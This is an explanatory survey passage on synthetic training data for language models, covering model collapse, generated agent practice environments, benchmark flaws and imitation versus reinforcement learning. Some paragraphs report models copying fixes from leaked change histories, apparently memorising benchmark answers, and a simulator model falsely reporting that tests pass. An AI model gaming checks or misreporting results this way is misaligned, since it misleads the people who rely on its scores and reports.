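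Rewriting text with a language model can also add falsehoods. Yu and Xiong had a 1-billion-parameter model turn web pages into questions and answers and other task-like formats, and only 34.8% of the results were on topic and correct according to the source. They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding good writing, faithfulness to the page and text the student model had not yet learned. The faithful share rose to 96.1%. This figure may be too high because the model that judged faithfulness had also supplied the reward, but an independent check found that names in the generated text also matched the source better.

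### When real text runs short

Kim and colleagues studied how much rephrasing can help when training text is limited. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens from 164,000 web documents, with no limit on training time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 32 rephrasings of each document. With the rephrasings, the smaller model's loss on unseen web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as from having 1.48 times as much real data.

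Joining the pieces into long "megadocuments" worked better. One version placed all the rephrasings of a page before the original, which raised the factor from 1.48 to 1.64. In another, the generator split the page into parts and inserted a passage before each new part explaining how that part followed from the text so far, which raised the factor to 1.80. Megadocuments helped mainly by letting the student train about five times longer before it began to memorize its data.

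Generated text helps, but it takes a lot of it to match a small amount of real text. With 32 rephrasings of about 708 tokens for every document, the generator produced about 3.7 billion tokens, which had the same effect as 96 million extra real tokens, or about 39 generated tokens for each real one. For the inserted explanations, the ratio was about 14 to 1. Robots needed between one and eight simulated demonstrations to replace a real one, though a demonstration and a token are very different units. A simulator can also compute what happens when the mug is somewhere new, while all 32 rephrasings cover the same page.

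Text is cheap to generate. Niklaus and colleagues produced the 486-billion-token FinePhrase dataset in about 14,700 GPU hours. At $2.50 per GPU hour, it would have cost about $37,000, or 8 cents per million tokens.

Yu and Xiong report a much larger benefit than Kim and colleagues. Their student models had only a tenth of the text that would normally suit their size. A 400-million-parameter student averaged 46.8% on nine benchmarks when it trained repeatedly on 800 million real tokens, 50.3% when generated text was added, and 51.2% when it had an ample supply of different web pages. By this measure, the generated text was worth 5.2 times as much real data as repetition. A 2-billion-parameter student, twice the size of the generator, scored slightly higher with generated text (58.6%) than with the ample supply of web pages (57.8%).

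The choice of measure probably matters too, since Kim and colleagues calculated their factors from loss on ordinary web text. Their repetition baseline was also stronger, because they tuned it carefully to prevent memorization. When Yu and Xiong removed the reward for faithfulness, the smaller student's score fell from 50.3% to 48.5%.

### How variety disappears over generations

In all these experiments, real text was still available. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024), examines models trained on their predecessors' output, generation after generation. The researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy and variety model collapse. Rare events disappear first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

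A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows the mechanism. Suppose the true distribution has mean 0 and variance $\sigma_0^2 = 1$, and someone draws $n = 100$ samples from it. The maximum-likelihood fit, the curve that makes the samples most probable, has

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{\mu})^2$$

The estimated mean $\hat{\mu}$ is the center of these particular samples, so they lie a little closer to it than to the true mean. As a result, the fitted variance is on average only $1 - 1/n$, or 99%, of the variance of the distribution behind the samples. Now draw 100 new samples from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, fit again and repeat. After $k$ generations, the expected variance is

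$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2$$

With $n = 100$, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. A few high-variance runs pull up this average, and in a typical run only about 13% is left.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the expected variance at 1, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero in practically every run. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance.

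This process is slow when each generation has plenty of data. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show that the number of generations it takes grows roughly in proportion to $n$. They also studied a simple model that only learns how often each word occurs. If a word appears $\lambda$ times in the original text, the probability that it survives $k$ generations is at least

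$$1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$$

A word that appears 1,000 times has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving 100 generations. For a word that appears ten times, the guaranteed minimum chance is just under 10%. Once a generation's text omits a word, this model gives it zero probability, so the word never returns.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset of the same size, and trained the next generation on that. Over successive generations, the text became more predictable, but later models also made errors that the first would almost never have made. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation continued with text about translation into more than 100 languages. When the team kept 10% of the original data at each generation, performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained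 for twice as many passes over their data, so keeping the original data may not explain all of the difference.

### Keeping the original data

The bell-curve example discards all earlier data at every step. Developers have little reason to do this, since they can keep their old datasets. *Position* (2025), which counts eight definitions of model collapse, argues that many of the best-known predictions of collapse rest on this unrealistic assumption.

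In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small language models on children's stories, using each model's output to help train the next. When the output replaced the previous data, loss on the original kind of story rose with each generation. When they added the output to all the earlier data, loss stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, but that doesn't affect the comparison.

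Accumulation has a similar effect in the bell-curve example. If each generation adds 100 samples and the next fit uses all the samples so far, the expected variance becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \sigma_0^2 \prod_{i=1}^{k} \left(1 - \frac{1}{n\,i^2}\right)$$

The batch added at step $i$ is only $1/i$ of the data, so its random error has less influence as $i$ grows. After 100 generations, 98.4% of the variance is left instead of 37%, even though only 1% of the samples are real. Similarly, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the error of linear models keeps growing if new data replaces old but stays below a fixed limit if data accumulates. Making each synthetic dataset larger while still discarding the old data slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

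*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extends this to a broad class of models fitted by maximum likelihood. Under standard smoothness conditions, the models stay close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. Without those conditions, the second model can fail even when the first is excellent and the original data is still in the training set, as Barzilai and Shamir show with artificial families of distributions. They expect neural networks to meet most of the conditions at least approximately.

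Kang and colleagues tested larger language models, though only for a single generation. Some earlier theory had suggested that even a small share of synthetic data would hurt. They found no such damage when they mixed rephrased text with web text, but textbook-style text often raised the loss as the theory predicts. This may be because rephrased text draws variety from its source pages that a generator working from keywords can't supply.

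### Checking the output

Filtering is another way to avoid collapse, because the filter can add information that the generator lacks. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a filter, the digits degenerated badly. When an outside verifier removed poor samples in each round, the digits became clearer, until they looked similar to those from a generator trained on 60,000 real images.

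The verifier also limits how far the model can improve. Yi and colleagues analyzed this for linear regression, where the model has to estimate the true coefficients $\theta^\star$. The verifier has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts a synthetic example $(x, y)$ only if

$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \le r\lVert x \rVert + \sigma_c$$

Here $r$ sets how strict the verifier is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. At first, filtering can bring the model closer to the truth by removing its worst errors. But over many rounds the model converges to $\theta_c$, however strict the verifier is. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model ends up with the same error, and early gains can turn into losses.

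When Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to summarize news articles, they also saw early gains that later leveled off. Summaries have no exact test of quality, so any verifier for them will have some bias. A developer can test a computer program by running it, and the result doesn't depend on what another model has learned.

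## How are practice environments generated for language-model agents?

Software is well suited to generated practice because a computer can run a program and test the result. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web search. Developers now generate thousands of environments for agents to practice in, and agents trained in them often do better on outside tests. Unlike a simulated kitchen for a robot, a software environment can be the same system the agent will use later. The checker that grades the agent's work is often the weak point, because even tests that experts have reviewed can reject correct work.

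### Building one environment

Suppose a developer wants agents to practice on the online shop's program. The developer starts with a repository, which holds the program's files, their history of changes and usually a set of tests. The developer then installs the program in a container, an isolated setup that behaves like a separate computer and can start from the same state every time. One of the tests places an order and counts the charges, and it currently passes.

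A script then deletes the line that marks an order as paid. When the developer runs the tests again, the one that counts charges fails. It becomes a fail-to-pass test, which a correct repair should make pass. The tests that still pass become pass-to-pass tests, which guard against a repair that breaks the shopping cart. If $F$ and $P$ are these two sets, the score of a program $x$ is

$$R(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ passes every test in } F \cup P \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

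The environment is validated by scoring two programs whose correct scores are known. The broken program must score 0, or the task is already solved. The original program must score 1, or the task may be unsolvable, for example because a test needs a website that the container can't reach.

The agent receives the broken program, a written bug report, a command line and a file editor. The developer hides the scoring tests so that the agent can't write code that satisfies only them. The developer must also remove the later change history, because it may contain the original repair. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes both this precaution and a ban on internet access in the group's own tests of coding agents.

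### Turning real software into tasks

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) automated most of this work for 128 public Python repositories. An agent installed each program, and a person spent about eight minutes per repository checking the instructions and setting up how test results would be read. The team then generated faults in bulk, kept those that broke at least one test, and had a language model write bug reports. This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work, although the money covered bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks.

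To test the tasks, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt about 8,700 of them, then trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to imitate 5,016 successful attempts. The open model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 7% to 40.2%. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, which the team kept out of the training set. Claude's skill also contributed to the gain, since the open model learned from Claude's actions. The result was a record for open-weight models in April 2025, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a top score of 97.0% in September 2026.

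The team compared ways of inserting faults by training a smaller model on 507 successful attempts from each.

| How the fault arises | Candidates that break a test | Cost per candidate | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a fault on request | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
| A program makes random edits | 40.2% | almost nothing | 8.6% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description and gets it wrong | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
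| A model undoes a change that programmers once made | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |

Each success rate has an uncertainty of 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, so the last three methods are indistinguishable, and even the low score for requested faults could be due to chance. Random edits therefore work well for the effort they take. Variety had a clearer effect. With the number of training attempts fixed at 700, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories as that number increased from 4 to 100. Harder tasks weren't consistently better for training.

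Other developers build environments from real bugs that programmers reported and fixed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek searched millions of such reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent built a container for each promising case, and DeepSeek kept the case only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no others. This produced tens of thousands of environments in several programming languages.

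Researchers disagree about whether real faults make better training data. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training on real GitHub changes raised a model's success on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. It also reports that training on SWE-smith's tasks gave slightly worse results than training on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real tasks. Yang and colleagues had earlier found that SWE-smith's tasks gave better results, beating SWE-Gym's published result by about 8 percentage points with the same number of training attempts. But those two results came from different agent software, so the 2026 comparison, which trained on both sets in the same way, is better evidence. Real tasks also have an advantage on SWE-bench Verified because it consists of real GitHub changes.

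Developers can combine the two sources. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes inserting new faults into validated environments, rewriting the tasks or making them harder.

### The gap between practice and use

Software environments can use real tools and have no physics to approximate. DeepSeek used real search engines, coding tools and notebooks for about 81,000 of its 85,000 agent tasks. An agent can also practice on the same software it will maintain. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on an older version of SymPy, a mathematics library. Its success rate on later SymPy tasks was 21.2%, compared with 13.6% after training on 100 repositories. The test had only 22 tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

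The remaining gap comes from the choice of tasks, because real tools don't prepare an agent for kinds of work it has never practiced. Half of SWE-smith's faults involve edits of five lines or fewer, and every task comes with a bug report and a test. Programmers also handle vague requests and make design decisions that no test covers.

### Puzzles with exact answers

Some environments need no existing software. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 puzzle generators in areas such as algebra, logic, graph theory and games, each with its own checker. For example, a generator could create a random map of towns and roads as a puzzle in which the model must find the shortest route between two towns, then compute the answer with a standard algorithm. Adding towns makes the puzzle harder. The generators can produce a practically endless supply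 of puzzles, and a model can't memorize answers to puzzles that don't exist yet.

Like a physics simulator, a puzzle generator gets its information from rules that people wrote. But the rules fully define the puzzle, so they can't be inaccurate in the way a friction coefficient can. However, few users need an agent to solve such puzzles, so the training is useful only if the skills carry over to other work. Newer collections are meant to be broader. *TRON* (2026) extends the approach to images, with 520 environments that draw a new picture for each puzzle and compute the correct answer from the data used to draw it.

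### Databases and tools that a model writes

Much of the work people want from agents, such as booking a trip or refunding an order, happens inside business software that developers can't freely use for training. A language model can write a substitute. DeepSeek had an agent produce 1,827 such environments with 4,417 tasks. Given a topic such as travel planning, the agent collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote functions to look it up. It then proposed a simple task and wrote one program to solve it and another to check the solution. The solution could use only the tools available in training, and the agent revised the programs until the solution passed. It then made the task harder and repeated the process.

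In one example, the user wants a three-day trip that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs at least 800 yuan, that day's two meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total and the attraction less than 120. A city with 20 hotels, 30 restaurants and 30 attractions offers 522,000 ways to plan one day. Finding a good plan among them takes work, but checking one only requires looking up a few prices and ratings.

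DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. These tasks were still hard. On a sample of 50, the model that had generated them succeeded 12% of the time, and the best outside model, GPT-5, succeeded 62% of the time. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone improved scores on three outside benchmarks of tool use. An earlier DeepSeek model, which had reinforcement learning only on coding and search, showed no such improvement. This suggests that task variety matters even when the narrower environments are real.

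Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public account of this method in *Agent World Model*. They started with the names of 100 popular websites and had GPT-5 write 1,000 environments with ten tasks each, for about $57 per 100 environments. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. If the task is to cancel an order, the agent calls the shop's cancellation tool, which changes a row in the database. A program compares the database before and after, and a language model then uses that comparison and the record of the agent's actions to decide whether the agent completed the task.

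The team trained three Qwen3 models by RL on 526 of the environments. For comparison, they trained the same models with the same tasks and tools, but with GPT-5 simulating the environments instead of code running them. They also tested EnvScaler, a rival system with 191 generated environments. The table shows scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on three outside benchmarks.

| Training | Calling functions (BFCLv3) | Customer service (τ²-bench) | Real online services (MCP-Universe) |
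|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 plays the environments | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Environments run as code | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Only the team's own environments improved all three scores. Training on EnvScaler produced the best customer-service score but lowered the other two. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with the customer-service benchmark, which would make it an example of training on too narrow a range of tasks.

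Most of the gain came on easy tasks. On the function-calling benchmark, the score rose by 26.7 points on tasks that need few calls but by only 1.1 points on the hardest. The model may have learned mainly to use tools in the right format, which the training also rewarded directly. It also became slightly worse at recognizing when no tool fits the request.

A 4-billion-parameter model became much worse after training in only 10 environments, probably because it adapted too closely to them. With 100 environments it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further. Robot policies had similarly improved when training varied the table height and camera position.

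### When a language model plays the environment

A language model can also take the place of the running software. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DreamGym, a system that does this for tasks where practice on the real system is slow or risky. For example, a website may have no way to undo a purchase, and thousands of practice attempts could overload it.

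DreamGym is the text counterpart of a robot world model. At each step, a language model $M$ receives the task $\tau$, the history of states $s$ and actions $a$, and a few similar steps $d_1, \dots, d_k$ from earlier attempts. It writes out its reasoning, then produces the next state and the reward:

$$(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1}) = M(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t;\; d_1, \dots, d_k;\; \tau)$$

If the agent clicks "add to cart", $M$ writes a short description of the page that should appear next. The description leaves out most of the page's code, which makes the prediction easier.

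The team trained three small models with two RL methods, in real environments or in DreamGym. The table gives average success over the six combinations of model and method.

| Practice | Online shopping (WebShop) | Household tasks in text (ALFWorld) | Websites (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 steps in the real environment | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| DreamGym only | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

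Practice in DreamGym worked almost as well as practice in the real environments on shopping tasks and somewhat worse on household tasks. With a few real steps added, it worked better than real practice on shopping and about as well on household tasks. On WebArena it nearly doubled the success rate, but the agents still failed nearly nine times in ten. The "real" environments are benchmark software, so the results don't cover live websites.

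Like most robot world models, DreamGym needed real data in advance. It trained $M$ on recordings of earlier attempts in the same environments. With 10,000 recorded steps for training $M$, far fewer than 80,000, an agent that practiced with it could succeed on more than half of the shopping tasks.

Using a language model to simulate the environment reintroduces a version of the sim-to-real gap, because the model can generate false responses. Suppose the agent repairs the shop's payment function and asks to run the tests. A real computer would run them, but a language model may just generate a message that they all pass because the repair looks plausible. It may also leave out an order that the agent placed ten steps earlier. When Chen and colleagues removed the interaction history, GPT-4o rated the generated steps as less consistent. Removing the written reasoning led to more invented facts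 and lowered the success rate of agents trained on shopping from 63.9% to 55.8%.

Wang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-5 is more direct evidence of the problem. Running the environments as code gave higher success than having GPT-5 simulate them for all three model sizes on all three benchmarks, though some differences were small. Code was also faster, since GPT-5 had to write a response at every step. One remedy is to restrict the model to tools it can simulate well. *SynthTools* (2025) describes 6,800 model-simulated environments whose developers tested each tool and removed those the model couldn't simulate reliably.

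Generated databases fall in between. Their code records every order, so none are lost, but GPT-5 wrote the shop's rules. A real shop may have a refund policy that GPT-5 didn't include.

### Models that invent their own tasks

A fixed set of tasks loses value as the agent improves, because it learns little from a task it always solves. Chen and colleagues therefore had DreamGym create variations of tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task with rewards $r_i$ of 0 or 1 and succeeds in a fraction $p$ of them, the task's value is

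$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

This value is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and highest when it succeeds half the time. Without the new tasks, the agents' success rate on shopping fell from 63.9% to 57.3%. Lee and colleagues had used a similar idea for walking robots, favoring terrain that the current policy could sometimes cross.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) goes further by having one model both invent and solve programming tasks. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The solver may then have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples. For the online shop, the program might apply a discount to a basket of goods, and the solver would have to work out the total.

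The training system keeps a proposed task only if the program runs, does nothing unsafe and gives the same output every time. A program that prints the current time fails the last requirement because it has no fixed answer. Running the program gives the correct answer, so the model can be wrong about its own program without corrupting the training data. But running it doesn't show whether the task is worth learning, and a model may keep inventing variations of what it already knows. The method's "zero data" refers only to the tasks, because the model has already been pretrained.

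### How environments fail

Three software developers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified to remove vague descriptions and unfair tests. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks still had errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks on which o3 often failed. But those 82 are already 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, well above the earlier estimate.

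In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test checked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a working repair that used a different name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description reported a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

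These flaws make the benchmark's later scores suspicious. If Vals AI ran all 500 tasks, a model that scored 97.0% failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. A likely explanation, based on OpenAI's audit, is that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included a required setting that was missing from the task description, along with the software version that introduced it.

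Tests can also be too weak. A test that places one order and counts the charges would pass a "repair" that blocks every customer's second order. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken, including some whose tests pass incomplete repairs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a related problem when it showed four project maintainers repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, would have rejected many of the repairs.

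Even a correct test is of little use if the environment leaks the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after it found that some models had copied fixes from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder. Leaks also affect what a model learns. When Yang and colleagues included a scoring test in the bug reports used for training, the model learned to often skip reproducing the bug, a step that a programmer without such a test would need. It tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 later tasks, compared with 379 after training on ordinary reports.

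Similar flaws probably occur in training environments, since developers build many of them from the same kind of GitHub changes. Tests that are too strict penalize correct work during training, and tests that are too weak reward incomplete work. Environments written entirely by a model have further bugs. When two language models inspected 100 of Wang and colleagues' environments, they found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, and judged that 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks were blocked. A strict checking program marks an agent as failing if a broken tool prevents it from finishing. This may be why training with the checking program alone gave worse results than training that also used a language model's judgment.

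Developers now use agents to look for such faults. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a process in which one agent builds an environment and removes traces of the solution. Several others attempt the task, and a separate agent inspects their attempts for factual errors, mismatched tests and loopholes. OpenAI's second audit suggests that agent review will catch many faults but miss some. Agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249. The largest difference was in weak tests, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

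## Why does learning from one's own attempts differ from copying good examples?

A practice environment can supply training data in two ways. A developer can record successful attempts by a person or a stronger model and train the policy to copy them, as SWE-smith's developers did with Claude's repairs. Or the policy can make its own attempts, called on-policy data, and learn from how they turn out. These attempts cover the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to, which good examples usually leave out. Training on them also tends to erase fewer earlier skills, although careful tuning removes much of imitation's disadvantage. But a policy that never succeeds at a task learns nothing from a pass-or-fail score.

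### How small errors grow

Suppose a robot arm learned to put mugs in sinks from demonstrations in which the gripper always met the handle squarely. If the policy turns the gripper a little too far, the camera image doesn't look like any in the demonstrations, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too. Language models have the same problem because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next one. A model that starts repairing the wrong function in the shop's program has to continue from a situation that appears in none of the good examples.

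Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability of a wrong action in the situations that occur in the expert's demonstrations, and let $T$ be the number of steps in an attempt. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost $J$ of the copied policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

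where $\pi^*$ is the expert. The square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps in all. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the policy would make one mistake on average if it stayed in familiar situations. The bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is the most that 100 steps can cost. A policy that is right 99% of the time on the demonstrations could therefore still fail almost completely on its own.

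Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a milder case in which each output depends on the one before. Imagine 100 yes-or-no answers that should all be the same, and a policy that copies the previous answer but flips it by mistake 1% of the time. During training the previous answer is always correct, so the error rate is 1%. When the policy runs alone, one flip makes every later answer wrong until it happens to flip back. Answer number $t$ is wrong if the policy has flipped an odd number of times by then. Adding up the probabilities of this gives the expected number of wrong answers:

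$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2} \approx 29$$

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which asks the expert about the situations that the policy actually reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record every situation it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples, train a new policy on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

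For a policy that has error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches by itself, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If a mistake affects only one step, $u$ is 1, and the extra cost in the example is at most 1 instead of 100. If the expert needs a few steps to recover and $u$ is 5, the extra cost is at most 5. If the mistake smashes the mug, even the expert can't recover, so $u$ can be close to 100 and the advantage disappears. DAgger's own guarantee adds a small constant to this bound and requires many rounds of training. The proof also assumes a simpler kind of loss function than neural networks usually have.

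Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A policy that copied a person's steering didn't improve when trained on more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely included a recovery. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the copied policy often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

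DAgger was also tested on a task closer to writing text, in which a program reads a handwritten word letter by letter and uses its last guess to help with the next. The program read 83.6% of letters correctly when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. The gain was small because the previous guess was only a small part of the input. But in a long attempt by a language model, most of the input can be the model's own earlier output.

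The walking robot ANYmal learned in a similar way. In the simulator, a teacher policy supplied the right action for every state the student reached. This is much harder to do for most language-model tasks. In bug fixing, for example, a programmer would have to read thousands of half-finished, faulty fixes and write the best next step for each. Developers therefore usually replace the expert with a score for the whole attempt or with another model.

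### Learning from a score

Suppose a language model makes eight attempts to fix the double-charging bug, and two pass the tests. Their rewards are 1 and the other six are 0. A common RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage $A_i$ by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

The mean $\bar{r}$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If $x$ is the task and $y_i$ is the text of attempt $i$, the update reduces the loss

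$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

apart from some safeguards against large steps. This makes the two successful attempts more likely and the six failures less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, so a successful repair's useless detours become more likely too. Over many groups such accidents partly cancel, while the steps that really matter keep turning up in successes.

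Imitation uses almost the same loss, with the expert's answer in place of $y_i$ and every advantage set to 1. The main difference is that the expert wrote the text instead of the model.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^8$, which is 10% when $p$ is 25%, 92% when $p$ is 1%, and over 99% when $p$ is 0.1%. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that training with pass-or-fail rewards collapsed on programming problems that the original model never solved. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on physics problems it almost never solved. Training with rewards raised its success rate on a problem only after it had produced a correct answer to that problem at least once.

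Language models can learn through reinforcement learning (RL) because pretraining has already made them likely enough to produce some correct attempts. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, made this approach widely known. Its rewards came from automatic checks, such as comparing a math answer with the known solution or running tests on a program. DeepSeek also applied RL directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on demonstrations (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). Many researchers hoped that RL would let language models discover their own strategies, as game-playing programs had.

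The model writes these attempts, so they are synthetic data, but unlike a rephrased web page, each comes with a verdict from outside the model. The average amount of new information in one verdict, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail verdict on an attempt gives the model at most 1 bit of information on average. The figure is 0.81 bits when the model succeeds a quarter of the time and 0.01 bits when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. That is very little for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, although error messages and search results can add more along the way. In mathematics, the verdict usually depends on an answer that a person has already worked out, so the model learns something that people already knew.

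### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation gives much more detailed feedback. The student model writes an attempt, and a stronger teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens at that point. As *Muted Distillation* (2026) defines it, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_S(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ is the student and $h_t$ contains the task and the student's text so far. Suppose the student's repair marks an order as paid before the bank has confirmed the charge. If the student gave the decisive token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, its advantage is about −3.0. A sensible token that the student gave 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.9 gets about +0.4. The student therefore gets feedback on where it went wrong even if all eight attempts fail.

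Like DAgger, on-policy distillation uses an expert's judgment in situations the learner reaches by itself. Ordinary distillation, where the student copies the teacher's text, has the same compounding-error problem as any imitation. But in both kinds of distillation, the new information comes from the teacher rather than from running the program, so the student can also pick up the teacher's mistakes. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points to a further risk, which is that the student's attempts determine where the teacher gives scores, and the teacher may be unreliable when it continues from a strange, half-wrong attempt.

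Over many attempts, the update reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the student to the teacher, a measure of how different two distributions are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_y \pi_S(y) \log \frac{\pi_S(y)}{\pi_T(y)}$$

When a student model learns from its own attempts, the penalty is large if it often writes something that the teacher would almost never write. But *Muted Distillation* explains that the penalty is small if the student drops one of several good solutions that the teacher would use. As a result, the student's answers may become less varied.

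Expert supervision can help a model when reinforcement learning (RL) on its own attempts doesn't. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a small web agent. On one set of tasks, RL added nothing, whatever model it started from, while a pilot with expert supervision raised the original model's success rate by 30 percentage points. The agent's varied attempts were no better than its single most likely one, so RL had little to select from.

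Distillation usually requires a stronger teacher, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead use a copy of the student as the teacher, with a good demonstration added to its prompt. For the shop program, the student would write a repair without help, and the copy would score each token of the attempt after reading a correct repair. The copy's advantage comes from the demonstration rather than greater ability. The method uses a fixed set of demonstrations to give feedback on the student's own attempts.

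### Does practice preserve old skills?

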